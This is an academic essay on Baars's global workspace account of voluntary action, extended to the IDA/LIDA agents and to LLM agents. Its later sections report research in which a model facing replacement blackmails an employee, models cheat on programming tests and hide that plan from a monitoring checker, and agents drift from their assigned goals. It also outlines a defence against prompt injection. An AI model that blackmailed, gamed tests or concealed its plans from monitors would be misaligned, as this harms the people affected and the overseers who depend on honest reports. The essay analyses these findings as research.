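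These results make Libet's conscious veto harder to defend. If a person notices his urge 200 milliseconds before moving and needs about that long to stop, he has almost no time to consider whether he should. A self-generated veto might be faster, since he doesn't have to see a red light first, but nobody has shown that it is. Baars's theory allows more time, because editing can begin before the person notices the urge.

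### Wegner and the feeling of willing

Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, rather than perceiving it directly. A person feels that he willed an action if he had a thought just before it, the thought matched what he did, and no other cause was apparent. If so, the feeling and the causation can each occur without the other.

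In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people rest their hands on a small board that moved a cursor over pictures of objects. Both wore headphones and stopped the cursor every half minute or so. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and on some trials forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. On those trials the real participant heard the word "swan" through the headphones, and rated the stop as more intended if the word came one or five seconds before it than if the word came thirty seconds before or one second after.

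This shows that people can misjudge their part in an ambiguous event shared with somebody else. Pierson and Trout object that it is a huge leap from unusual cases, such as hypnosis and brain stimulation, to the conclusion that nobody's everyday choices are what they seem. The board experiment has the same limitation, because people rarely share control of their hands.

Wegner's argument weakens the part of Baars's account that relies on people's sense of having acted. Baars infers that the fiat is conscious from the fact that people can say when they are going to act, and he sorts voluntary from involuntary acts partly by how they seem to the person. If the sense of willing is an inference, people could feel that they willed an act when they didn't, or not feel it when they did. Baars already accepts that people often misidentify the causes of their actions.

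The argument does much less to weaken the claim that a conscious image recruits the action. Wegner's own theory requires a thought before the action, and he disputes only whether the feeling of willing shows that the thought caused it. *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition* (Haggard, 2019) attributes to modern neuroscience the view that the experience of volition is a consequence of neural activity and not a cause of it. A similar distinction applies to this view. For Baars the conscious image is also a product of brain activity, and his theory depends on whether the rest of the brain would respond to the goal in the same way if the goal had not reached the workspace.

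### Goals and stop signals outside awareness

Social psychologists have claimed that a goal can influence behavior without being conscious. In 2001 John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and others gave some people a word-search puzzle containing words such as "win", "strive" and "succeed", and gave others a puzzle with neutral words. The first group did better on later puzzles. In another version, the experimenter used an intercom to tell people to stop, and 57% of those who had seen the achievement words kept working, compared with 22% of the rest. The participants didn't think the words had affected them.

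Attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the effect of achievement words on performance and failed both times. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled hundreds of effects and found that words had a small average influence on behaviour (an effect size of about 0.35), which was larger when people valued the goal. They saw little sign that selective publication explained this influence, but no statistical correction can fully make up for missing unpublished studies. The average effect is probably above zero, but any one famous experiment may still be wrong.

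Even a reliable effect would not refute Baars's theory, in which a conscious word can activate an unconscious goal context that then shapes what the person does. The participants saw the words consciously and were unaware only of their influence. They were also working on the puzzle consciously, so the words changed how hard they tried at something they already meant to do. In an experiment that Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues published in 2007, people likewise knew they were supposed to squeeze a grip, and they squeezed harder when a pound coin flashed up too briefly to see than when a penny did.

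A serious counterexample would be a goal that a person never consciously held but that led him to put together an action he had never performed. The limited evidence points the other way. In 2009 Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene flashed digits that people could not see. Participants did better than chance when they had to perform one operation on the digit, such as adding two or comparing it with five, but not when they had to do one and feed the result into the other. This fits the idea that a new sequence of steps requires the workspace. But an invisible digit leaves only a weak trace, and participants may have failed at the combined task just because two steps lose more of that trace than one.

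Simon van Gaal and colleagues showed that inhibition can also start without awareness. Their participants pressed a key as soon as a ring appeared, but had to hold back if a certain disc came first. On some trials the ring followed so quickly that it masked the disc. Participants could not tell that the disc had appeared, but they still responded more slowly and were slightly more likely not to respond at all. In a 2010 brain-imaging study, the invisible disc activated frontal regions that researchers associate with deliberate stopping, and the effect on behaviour was larger in people with stronger activity there.

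Baars can accept that unconscious systems hold an action back, since editing requires it. It is harder for him to explain how the unseen disc affected frontal control without a conscious broadcast, because he says that the workspace connects systems that otherwise have no routine access to one another. His best answer is that the participants had consciously learned what the disc meant and practised with visible ones, which set up a connection that later signals could use. If so, an invisible stop signal with a newly announced meaning should have no effect until people have practised responding to it when they can see it.

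### Images too brief to report

Baars's more general explanation for actions without a reported goal is that the image may have been conscious too briefly for the person to describe it. Independent evidence makes this plausible. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people grids of letters. They could report only about four letters, but they could read out almost any row if a tone indicated it immediately afterwards. They evidently had access to more letters than they could name before the rest faded. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state also say that the missing word flashed past before they could catch it.

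But the defence makes the premise almost impossible to disprove, because whenever a person reports no goal image, Baars can say it passed too quickly to report. An invisible coin or disc might likewise have been conscious for an instant. In 1988 Baars conceded that such flashes may not meet his own standard for consciousness, that people can accurately report what they experienced. He also noted, citing a personal communication from Libet, that some would think it improper to call them conscious. He suggested describing them as rapid, "potentially conscious" events that take up limited capacity.

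The theory changes if a goal has to enter the workspace but the person doesn't have to experience it. The premise is then about how information travels through the brain, and it could be true even if nobody were ever aware of a goal image. Baars can't use the evidence for either version to support the other.

Baars proposed ways to detect fleeting images. The most useful relies on his claim that any conscious event interferes with any other. A person would carry out an action while responding to tones played at random times. If a goal image occupies the workspace just before the action, responses to tones at that moment should slow down, even if the person reports no image. The slowing should be greater for a new action than for a practised one. If responses did not slow before a new action, that would be strong evidence against the premise that the goal image has to be conscious.

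Finding a slowdown would prove less, because preparing any movement may slow other responses, and Baars says that intentions use up limited capacity without having conscious qualities. An experimenter could deal with the first problem by keeping the movement the same, such as a single key press that follows either a rule the person has just heard or one he has practised for an hour. The second problem would remain, because either an image or an intention could cause the slowdown.

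Baars also suggests building on Pani's finding that mental images fade with practice and return when the task becomes harder. Experimenters could look for an intermediate stage at which trained observers notice the images only occasionally. But the return of an image wouldn't show that it had been present all along. His third proposal is to flash a picture of a farm, too briefly to report, just before someone is likely to say "barn door" by mistake. This is the weakest of the three, because an increase in slips would be just as consistent with an unconscious influence as with a fleeting conscious one.

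Asking people about their intentions at the time may be better than asking them afterwards. Matsuhashi and Hallett played tones at random while people moved a finger whenever they liked, and told them to cancel the movement if they were already thinking of making it when a tone came. From the missing movements, they estimated that the intention arose about 1.4 seconds before movement, more than a second earlier than Libet's participants had reported. People may thus have conscious intentions that they fail to notice or remember when they watch a clock, which is roughly what Baars's theory requires. But the tone may also have made them conscious of an intention that had been unconscious, and *Probing for Intentions* lists several other ways such probes could disturb what they measure.

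A brain signature of broadcasting would let experimenters test for a conscious goal image without relying on people's reports, but researchers don't agree on one. Dehaene's neural version of the workspace theory predicts a burst of frontal activity whenever the conscious content changes. In 2025 a large collaboration, set up by supporters of rival theories, found little sign of this burst when a picture that people were looking at disappeared. Until a signature is established, failing to detect one before an action would not show that the goal stayed out of the workspace.

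### Morsella on conflicts between actions

Ezequiel Morsella offers a narrower account of what consciousness does for action. In his supramodular interaction theory, published in 2005, consciousness lets separate systems influence the skeletal muscles together when those systems favour incompatible actions. For example, a swimmer underwater feels both the urge to breathe and the need not to, and someone holding a cup that is too hot feels the urge to drop it but holds on. Morsella thinks that without consciousness, one of the two tendencies would control the muscles alone, and the swimmer would inhale.

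He contrasts these cases with conflicts that the brain settles without the person noticing. The pupil adjusts to competing influences, and the brain combines the speech a person hears with the lip movements they see, but the person is aware only of the result. In a conflict over action, the person experiences both sides but not how the brain resolves it. Breathing during sleep also uses skeletal muscles, so on this view consciousness is necessary for conflicts over action but not for using those muscles.

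*The inevitable contrast* (Morsella and Poehlman, 2013) describes experiments in which people rated their urge to make a mistake from 1 to 8 after each trial. In one experiment, participants had learned to press one button for S or M and another for P or H, and had to respond only to the middle letter of a row. They reported weaker urges when all five letters were the same than when the outer letters differed from the middle one. Interference was greater for SSPSS, where the outer letters call for the other button, than for SSMSS, where the letters differ but the button is the same. This suggests that the rival action disturbs people, not merely the mismatched letters. But if Wegner is right about how people explain their own behaviour, participants may have noticed that they hesitated and inferred that their urge was strong.

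Baars and Morsella agree that the details of movement are unconscious and that consciousness brings together systems that would otherwise act separately. They disagree about actions that are new but unopposed, such as following an unfamiliar instruction that the person has no reason to resist. Baars says the goal has to be conscious to recruit the right processors. Morsella's theory requires consciousness only if another action competes for the same muscles, so an unconscious goal could in principle be enough.

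Van Gaal's masked disc is a bigger problem for Morsella than for Baars. The participants were ready to press, the disc was a signal not to, and the two tendencies jointly affected their muscles, although they were unaware of one of them. Morsella and Poehlman themselves cite recordings in which neurons in motor areas responded to a distracting action as well as the intended one, apparently without affecting awareness. Morsella could say these conflicts were too weak or too brief to require consciousness, but he would then need a way to measure the strength of a conflict in advance, just as Baars needs a way to detect an image that nobody reports.

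## Programs that act on a proposal unless something objects

The image that starts an action and the objection that stops it can't be observed directly in a person, but both leave a record in a computer program. In the late 1990s Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, began building such a program, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), for the US Navy, based on Baars's theory. It was meant to do the work of about 280 detailers, the Navy staff who find each sailor a new post at the end of a tour of duty.

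*An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (Franklin, 2003) describes a typical case. A sailor emails IDA to ask for a new post and may mention a preferred location. IDA looks up the sailor's record, searches the list of vacant jobs and scores each suitable job with a weighted sum of considerations such as moving costs and Navy policy. It then calculates how many months too early or too late the sailor would arrive, allowing for leave, travel and training. Finally, it chooses a job to offer and negotiates with the sailor by email.

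IDA's specialized processors are "codelets", small pieces of code that each watch for one kind of situation and do one job. Attention codelets gather information into coalitions, which compete for the workspace, and IDA broadcasts the winning coalition to all the codelets.

### The timer

James held that an idea leads to action unless another idea opposes it. A programmer also has to specify how long the idea must go unopposed. Franklin added a "timekeeper" codelet to do this, and kept it in LIDA, IDA's successor, which can also learn. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) gives the fullest version of the procedure.

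1. An attention codelet gets a proposal into the workspace, and the program broadcasts it.
2. The broadcast activates a routine for deliberate decisions, which copies the proposal into working memory and starts a timer.
3. If an objection reaches the workspace, the timer stops and resets.
4. If a supporting argument or a rival proposal reaches the workspace, the timer starts again.
5. If the timer runs out, the program adopts the current proposal.

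In their example, a thirsty person thinks of orange juice but objects that it is too sweet, then thinks of beer but objects that it is too early in the day. The person then remembers that juice is more nutritious. No further objection arises, so the person chooses the juice.

Two rules make endless argument less likely. A codelet loses some activation each time it reaches the workspace, so it is less likely to return, and the timer allows a little less time with each restart. Wallach and colleagues also wanted a supervising process to end deliberations that went on too long, but they had not yet implemented it.

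The trace below applies the procedure to a choice between jobs in Norfolk and San Diego, using invented numbers. Each job has a score out of 10 on each of four considerations, which two codelets weight differently.

| | Low moving cost | Suits the sailor | Navy priority | Dates fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| San Diego | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Codelet A's weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
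| Codelet B's weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With A's weights, San Diego scores 8.15 and Norfolk 5.1, so A proposes San Diego. With B's weights, Norfolk scores 8.3 and San Diego 4.3, so B proposes Norfolk. Suppose a codelet needs an activation of at least 0.5 to reach the workspace and loses 30% of its activation each time it gets there. Suppose also that each time the timer restarts, it runs for 20% less time than before.

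| Time | Event | Codelet's activation | Timer set to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A proposes San Diego | Falls from 1.00 to 0.70 | 1,000 ms |
| 400 ms | B proposes Norfolk | Falls from 0.90 to 0.63 | 800 ms |
| 900 ms | A proposes San Diego again | Falls from 0.70 to 0.49 | 640 ms |
| 1,400 ms | B proposes Norfolk again | Falls from 0.63 to 0.44 | 512 ms |
| 1,912 ms | The timer runs out and IDA offers Norfolk | | |

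Norfolk wins because B made the last proposal. If B's activation had started at 0.70 instead of 0.90, it would have fallen to 0.49 after B's first proposal, too low for B to return. A's second proposal would then have gone unopposed, and IDA would have offered San Diego at 1,540 milliseconds, even though the jobs and their scores were the same. In IDA itself, activation depends partly on how well a job satisfies a codelet's preferences, so a much better job should usually have an advantage. But when two jobs are about equally good, the choice may depend on which codelet runs out of activation first.

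The timer avoids the circularity in Baars's default execution. The program logs any objection, so an observer can find it without first knowing whether the action took place.

IDA also departs from Baars's theory, in which an unopposed goal is carried out without a further command. In IDA, the timekeeper has to mark the job before the program offers it. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2016), in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, add another stage. When the timer runs out, the proposal becomes a goal, so the end of the timer plays much the same role as James's fiat. The goal usually returns to the workspace and recruits routines that could achieve it, but those routines must still compete to be selected. An unopposed proposal in LIDA therefore becomes a goal by default, but not an action.

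Shortening the timer at each restart prevents endless argument, but it also weakens the veto unless objections arrive faster as the deliberation goes on. Suppose objections take 350 milliseconds on average to arrive, with a standard deviation of 80, as in the invented example of the race between acting and editing. If the timer starts at 500 milliseconds, only about 3% of objections will come too late. After three restarts, each 20% shorter, the timer allows 256 milliseconds, and about 88% will come too late.

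### What IDA and LIDA showed

IDA showed that a programmer can turn Baars's account of voluntary action into a working procedure, at least for a narrow task. Its emails fell into a few dozen types with fairly predictable content, and Franklin's team wrote all its codelets by hand. IDA therefore doesn't show how a processor could interpret a goal that nobody had prepared it for, and Baars doesn't explain this either.

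There is little evidence of how well IDA worked. By 2003 it could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. But two years into the project the Navy had changed its plans, and it now wanted a separate agent for each of more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin therefore had only tests in which detailers played the sailors, and no exchanges with actual sailors looking for a post. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, Franklin says that IDA matched the detailers' performance but gives no figures.

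Even a very good result wouldn't show that the timer helped. IDA had already scored each job, so it could have offered the one with the highest score. Franklin would have needed to compare both methods on the same sailors to find out whether proposals and objections led to better choices.

LIDA's comparisons with human data don't test the timer either, because they test perception and attention. One LIDA agent pressed a button when a light turned green, and its cycle of perceiving, attending and acting took 283 milliseconds on average. The modellers had set the length of each phase from neuroscientific evidence, so some of the agreement with human data came from those settings. Another agent responded to a target in 360 milliseconds when a cue had appeared on the same side and 380 when it had appeared on the other side, which was close to the human results.

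In *IDA on Will*, Franklin tries to connect the timer with Libet's experiment. He suggests that the readiness potential begins when an attention codelet, or its equivalent in the brain, starts to put forward a proposal. The proposal takes 350 to 400 milliseconds to become conscious, leaving 200 milliseconds for objections. The first stage might take longer because the brain has to set up a goal context for the decision, but Franklin points out that in his model this happens only after the proposal has become conscious. The interpretation also assumes that the readiness potential marks the start of a proposal, which Schurger's noise account gives reason to doubt.

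LIDA also applies ideomotor theory to a much smaller part of behaviour than James did. The timer is only for deliberate decisions, so LIDA applies James's rule mainly to the cases he considered exceptional. Most of its actions don't involve the timer. A thirsty agent reaches for a glass because the workspace has broadcast the thirst and the position of the glass, and an unconscious process then selects the reach. In an emergency, such as when a driver brakes before noticing that a car has swerved in front of him, LIDA skips the broadcast.

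### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents

Franklin and colleagues do not claim that LIDA has experiences. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a stronger claim about language agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. They argue from four premises that if global workspace theory is correct, some of these agents either are already conscious or would become so with a few simple changes.

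1. Consciousness is a kind of information processing, so an artificial system that processes information in the right way is conscious.
2. According to global workspace theory, a representation is conscious when it is in the global workspace.
3. A system has the right kind of workspace if it meets four conditions. It has modules that work in parallel. Their contents compete to pass through a bottleneck into the workspace, and both the modules and the workspace influence the result. The workspace maintains and manipulates those contents, partly to make them coherent. It then broadcasts the results to enough of the modules.
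4. Existing language agents come close to meeting these conditions, and existing technology could close the gap.

The third premise is more permissive than most versions of the theory, largely because of thought experiments. For example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine someone whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. They conclude that a workspace doesn't need a small capacity, because this person would surely still be conscious.

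Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent keeps its observations, beliefs and plans in one long text file. To choose an action, the program retrieves the entries that are most recent, important and relevant, and gives them to a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think these agents are conscious, because everything goes into the same file, so there are no clearly separate modules and nothing has to compete to get in.

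They therefore propose separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. At regular intervals, a "competition function" selects 50 items that may enter: the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. If someone insists on limited capacity, a second function can keep only the best 50 items in the workspace.

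An obvious objection is that a network of perhaps ten neurons could meet the same conditions, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. Another is that psychologists developed the theory to explain which of a person's mental states are conscious, not which systems are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have some sympathy with both objections, but reply that a critic should say what else consciousness requires, and that language agents either have the most likely candidates, such as thought or agency, or could easily acquire them.

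In 2025 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised a version of the second objection in a draft book on AI and consciousness. He argued that workspace theory can settle whether an AI system is conscious only if it holds for every possible system, and that evidence from people, or even from all vertebrates, can't establish that. The same year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others more cautiously treated a workspace as one of several indicators of consciousness drawn from different theories. Meeting the workspace conditions would then be some evidence of consciousness but wouldn't settle the question.

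Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Baars's ideomotor claim to explain how a broadcast leads to action. As they describe it, a conscious goal automatically recruits unconscious "effectors" that carry it out, unless the person consciously represents a conflicting goal. In Baars's 1988 account, unconscious goals can also block an action.

Their argument then leaves out the ideomotor claim. None of the four conditions requires that a goal in the workspace start an action by default, or that anything be able to stop it. In their proposed design, the workspace itself selects what the agent should do and sends the results back to the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans. No module starts carrying out a goal in response to its broadcast. An agent could therefore meet all four conditions without acting as Baars describes, so his theory of action needs a separate test.

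### From a written plan to a tool call

Suppose someone asks a language agent to free up space on a computer. The model writes, "The old log files are the largest, so I will delete them." It then writes a tool call, text in a fixed format that names a tool (here, a deletion command) and its inputs (a list of files). The program around the model recognises the format, runs the command and adds the result to the model's text. The model then continues, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

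In the simplest agents, the program runs any valid tool call without a further command, so the step from the call to the deletion is close to pure default execution. But a tool call is a poor match for a goal image because it lists exactly which files to delete, whereas in Baars's theory unconscious processors work out such details.

The sentence about the log files is more like a goal image, but the surrounding program does not act on it, so nothing happens to the files if the model writes the plan and then stops. The plan can lead to the deletion only by making the model more likely to write the call, and the model may instead ask the user for permission. A supporter of Baars could say that the model does the work of the processors that a goal recruits, while a critic could say that it makes a second choice when it writes the call. The same dispute arose over whether the image of "pterosaurus"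 or the intention to answer starts the speech.

A competing idea can still stop the deletion while the model is writing. The model may add, "But the user might need last week's logs", and change the plan. Once the model has completed the call, the simplest loop leaves no time for an objection. Unlike IDA's timer, the loop also sets aside no time before the call, so an objection comes up only if the model happens to write one. A developer can create an opportunity for objections by instructing the model to look for problems before every call.

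Limited capacity is harder to find in this agent. Many current models can take in the equivalent of several long books at once, so the plan to delete the files and the reason not to can both remain available. In Baars's theory, an objection works by driving the goal out of the workspace, whereas in this agent it has to outweigh a goal that is still there. The model's output is a bottleneck, because it writes one piece of text at a time and can't both make the call and refuse at the same point, but this doesn't limit what it can take into account.

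This makes Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's thought experiment less helpful for understanding action than for understanding consciousness. A person with ten thousand items in working memory might well be conscious, but a goal and all the objections to it could stay in mind together, so Baars would have to explain competition differently.

A basic agent also lacks separate processors that could object, unless parts of the model itself play that role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it makes no difference whether the three modules in their design use one language model or several. But it could make a large difference to editing, because if the same model writes the plan and looks for its flaws, it may make the same mistake both times.

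### Does the written plan cause the action?

Agents often do better if they write out their reasoning before acting. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested this with ReAct, an early version of the loop. In a text game about household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, the best run with written thoughts succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 45% without them. Writing thoughts helped overall, but this doesn't show that a particular plan caused the action that followed it. To test that, an experimenter has to change or remove the plan, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes.

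In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made changes of this kind to a model's written reasoning, cutting it short or adding mistakes, but they used multiple-choice questions instead of actions. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Writing out the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Written reasoning seems to matter more when the model can't easily reach the answer without it. This is a little like Baars's view that people need conscious access more for new problems than for routine ones.

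In 2025 Tong Wu and colleagues inserted instructions into the reasoning of models that think at length before they answer. In some tests, this raised the rate at which the models refused unsafe requests by up to 40 percentage points, so text inserted into a model's reasoning can strongly affect what it does. But a sentence inserted by an experimenter may not have the same effect as one the model would have written itself.

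*Thought Branches*, a 2025 study by Uzay Macar and colleagues, deals with this problem by having the model write the rest of its reasoning many times from a chosen point, then comparing the versions that contain a certain idea with those that don't. In an artificial scenario where a model facing replacement sometimes blackmails an employee, sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether it did so, although a reader might take them as its motive.

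Statements of a plan behaved differently. When the researchers removed an important one, the model often wrote it again in other words, and when they kept it from coming back, the outcome changed greatly. The goal seems to have been present in more than that sentence, much as a goal context is supposed to persist after its conscious image disappears. The comparison is loose, because the model could also have worked out the plan again from the remaining text.

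In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2, a fairly small Google model, often failed to act on its own correct reasoning. In a gambling task, the model had to find out which of several options paid best. Before each choice, it had to calculate which option was worth trying next, taking into account how little it knew about each. Its calculations were correct 87% of the time. But even after a correct calculation, it picked the best option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it picked the one that had paid best so far. Further training with rewards narrowed this gap between reasoning and action.

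Baars could say that the option with the best record competed strongly with the option the model had calculated. But this explanation would be circular if the choice were the only evidence of competition. Researchers could look for other evidence by hiding the record of past payments just before the model chooses. If the model then followed its calculation more often, the record had probably been competing with it.

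A model can also act on a goal that it doesn't write down. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for instance by making the tests end early. At first the model often stated its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised these statements, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a milder form of this in the same year. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

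These experiments suggest that a written plan can be one cause of an agent's next action, especially when the task is hard, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Baars could accept this, because he never thought people could report every goal image. He could look for the missing goal inside the model, as he looks for images too brief to report, but then the written plan would be at best an incomplete record of what starts the action.

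### Adding a separate checker

An agent comes closer to Baars's account of editing if something other than the model that wrote the plan can stop the call. The checker may be a second model, a set of rules or a person.

| | IDA | One model in a loop | Loop with a separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an objection can arrive | Until the timer runs out | Until the model completes the call | Also after the call, before the program runs it |
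| What can object | Any attention codelet with a relevant preference | The model that wrote the plan | The same model and the checker |
| What happens to the goal | Another proposal may replace it | It stays in the text unless the model changes course | It stays in the text, but the program doesn't run the call |

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests why a separate checker might help. Tsui placed an error in a model's own earlier answer or in the user's message. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message. The patients who notice other people's speech errors but miss their own show a similar pattern.

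Adding "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. The models could evidently detect many of the errors, but they tended to continue with what they had started. A pause for objections, like the one IDA's timer provides, may therefore achieve much of what a second model would. Tsui suggests that the models were trained on few examples of people correcting themselves, since training demonstrations rarely contain mistakes.

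A checker's success also depends on the information it receives. Baker and colleagues used a second model to detect cheating in the programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cases when it could read the first model's reasoning, but only 60% when it was given just the actions. This advantage disappears if the first model learns to hide its plans.

A checker made of fixed rules doesn't have to rely on the model's account of itself. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, which protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. It tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every tool call against a security policy before running it. For instance, it can block an agent from sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted email. The protected agent completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for an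 unprotected one. The rules can block only problems that somebody anticipated, a limit that Baars's editors are supposed not to have.

An agent with a checker still acts by default if the program runs the call when the checker gives no answer, just as IDA acts on a proposal that meets no objection. The agent no longer acts by default if the program waits for approval, as many coding agents do before they run a risky command, because each call then needs a separate "go" signal.

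## Whether a goal in a system prompt works as a goal context

A checker can stop a bad tool call, but some goal has to produce the call. Developers usually write an agent's goal in its system prompt, the text that comes before the task. Suppose a travel company gives its agent this instruction: "Book the cheapest refundable flight, and never spend over $400." A customer asks to fly from Chicago to Boston on Friday. The agent finds a non-refundable fare of $290 and refundable fares of $350 and $430. It chooses the $350 fare, fills in the customer's details and pays.

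In Baars's terms, a human travel agent given the same instruction would have a goal context that guided her through the booking. Something in the software may serve the same function, but that wouldn't show that the software experiences anything.

### Five marks of a goal context

Baars's account suggests five marks to look for.

| Mark | Human travel agent | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| It shapes conscious contents without being one | She passes over the $290 fare without thinking of the rule | It discusses only refundable fares and doesn't mention the limit |
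| It outlasts single steps | She still wants a refundable ticket while typing a surname | It applies the same conditions when it searches, chooses and pays |
| It nests with other goals | She books the flight to serve the customer | It searches in order to book, and books in order to finish the task |
| A conscious event evokes it | She hears the instruction | It processes the instruction before it starts |
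| It comes to notice when something violates it | She stops when a $60 bag fee takes the price to $410 | It writes that the total is over the limit |

A capable agent can behave in all these ways. The bag fee is the best evidence that a goal in a system prompt matches a goal context, because the instruction doesn't mention fees and the agent has to work out that they count towards the limit. Unlike IDA, the agent can apply its goal to an obstacle that nobody listed.

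### Why the prompt itself is a poor candidate

The software may get these results in a different way. At each step, the program gives the model the system prompt again, along with everything that has happened since. The goal may last only because the model can keep rereading it. Someone reading a shopping list can buy milk without having kept any intention to buy it. Some of Malerstein's amnesic patients, by contrast, went back to a puzzle they didn't remember.

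An agent can also often repeat its system prompt word for word when a user asks, so by Baars and McGovern's test of reportability, the prompt looks more like a content of the workspace than a hidden frame around it. Every later step can use the prompt, as with a broadcast. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design, an agent's plans are among the items that compete to enter the workspace.

As a piece of text, the prompt is closest to a written note. It isn't much like a broadcast because, unlike the contents of Baars's workspace, it stays in place for the whole task, next to pages of fares, and displaces nothing.

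A defender of the match can reply that the prompt's text only evokes the goal context, which is the model's internal state after processing that text. Baars makes the same distinction between a conscious question and the goal context it sets up. It is also possible to recite a goal without following it, as when a smoker states his resolution to quit while lighting a cigarette.

The defender can add that the model has higher goals that aren't in the prompt. Training gives it lasting dispositions, such as helping users and following developers' instructions. The model can't look these up in its text, and they persist from one task to the next, so they are better candidates for goal contexts than the prompt is. The spending limit also depends on one of these dispositions, because it has no effect unless the model tends to follow system prompts.

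This reply treats the goal context as an internal state, which nobody can read directly. For that state to be more than a label, it must have effects that rereading the system prompt can't explain.

### When the text changes or the history disagrees

Experimenters can change an agent's instructions halfway through a task, or give it a history that conflicts with them. Both methods build on a simulation in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent manages a fund's investments. Its system prompt sets either high profits or low emissions as the goal. The two goals always conflict, and the agent receives messages urging it to pursue the other one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep closely to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Agents were more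 likely to drift by failing to sell unsuitable shares than by making bad trades.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation. They measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable shares − money in unsuitable shares) ÷ total budget.

An agent that has invested its whole budget, with a quarter of it in unsuitable shares, scores 0.25. The newer models scored at or near zero over 30 steps of pressure, but some did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The table compares four models on this test and two others.

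| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After an edit to the system prompt | When the user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal | Usually follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | Identifies the goal but often fails to reach it | Adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt more often than the version without thinking |
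| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models |

Editing the prompt gives the most direct evidence of whether the goal is in the text or inside the model. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote its original prompt to ask for low emissions and let it continue for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, which suggests that they were rereading the goal from the prompt. An internal goal that guided them independently of the text should have persisted for a while, as unfinished goals do in people.

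Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit although the prompt no longer included that goal. The goal may have persisted without the instruction, but the models could also have been continuing the pattern of the fifteen profit-seeking steps still in the text. To rule out that second explanation, an experimenter would have to remove the history as well, or use one that fits both goals equally well.

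In another test, the prompt asked for low emissions at first and for profit once the agent passed a certain threshold. GPT-4o mini ran the 32-step first phase and ten steps of the second before the newer models took over. Most of the newer models then put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the low-emission shares they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps.

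The flight agent might make the same mistake if another agent handed it a half-finished booking at $430. It might pay for that fare even if it would never choose it itself. This would be a weakness in the fifth mark, because the agent would avoid a new violation but miss an existing one. But some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stuck to its goal consistently once the prompt specified that the whole budget included shares it already held.

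Menon and colleagues also had models rank hospital patients for treatment. The prompt told the models to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from the administration pressured them to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the prompt. This is some evidence against the claim that trained dispositions act as higher goals, since one might expect a disposition to prevent harm to override a rule about insurance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the prompt less consistently, but we can't tell from their scores whether they lost track of the goal or put something else above it.

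These experiments used ten runs per condition for the investments and five for the hospital, with models from 2024 and 2025. Later models may behave differently.

### When the customer asks for the $430 flight

Suppose the customer says, "Just book the $430 one." If the spending limit ranks above the customer's wishes, it should block the request. If the agent's highest goal is to be helpful, and the limit is only one way of helping, the agent may book it anyway.

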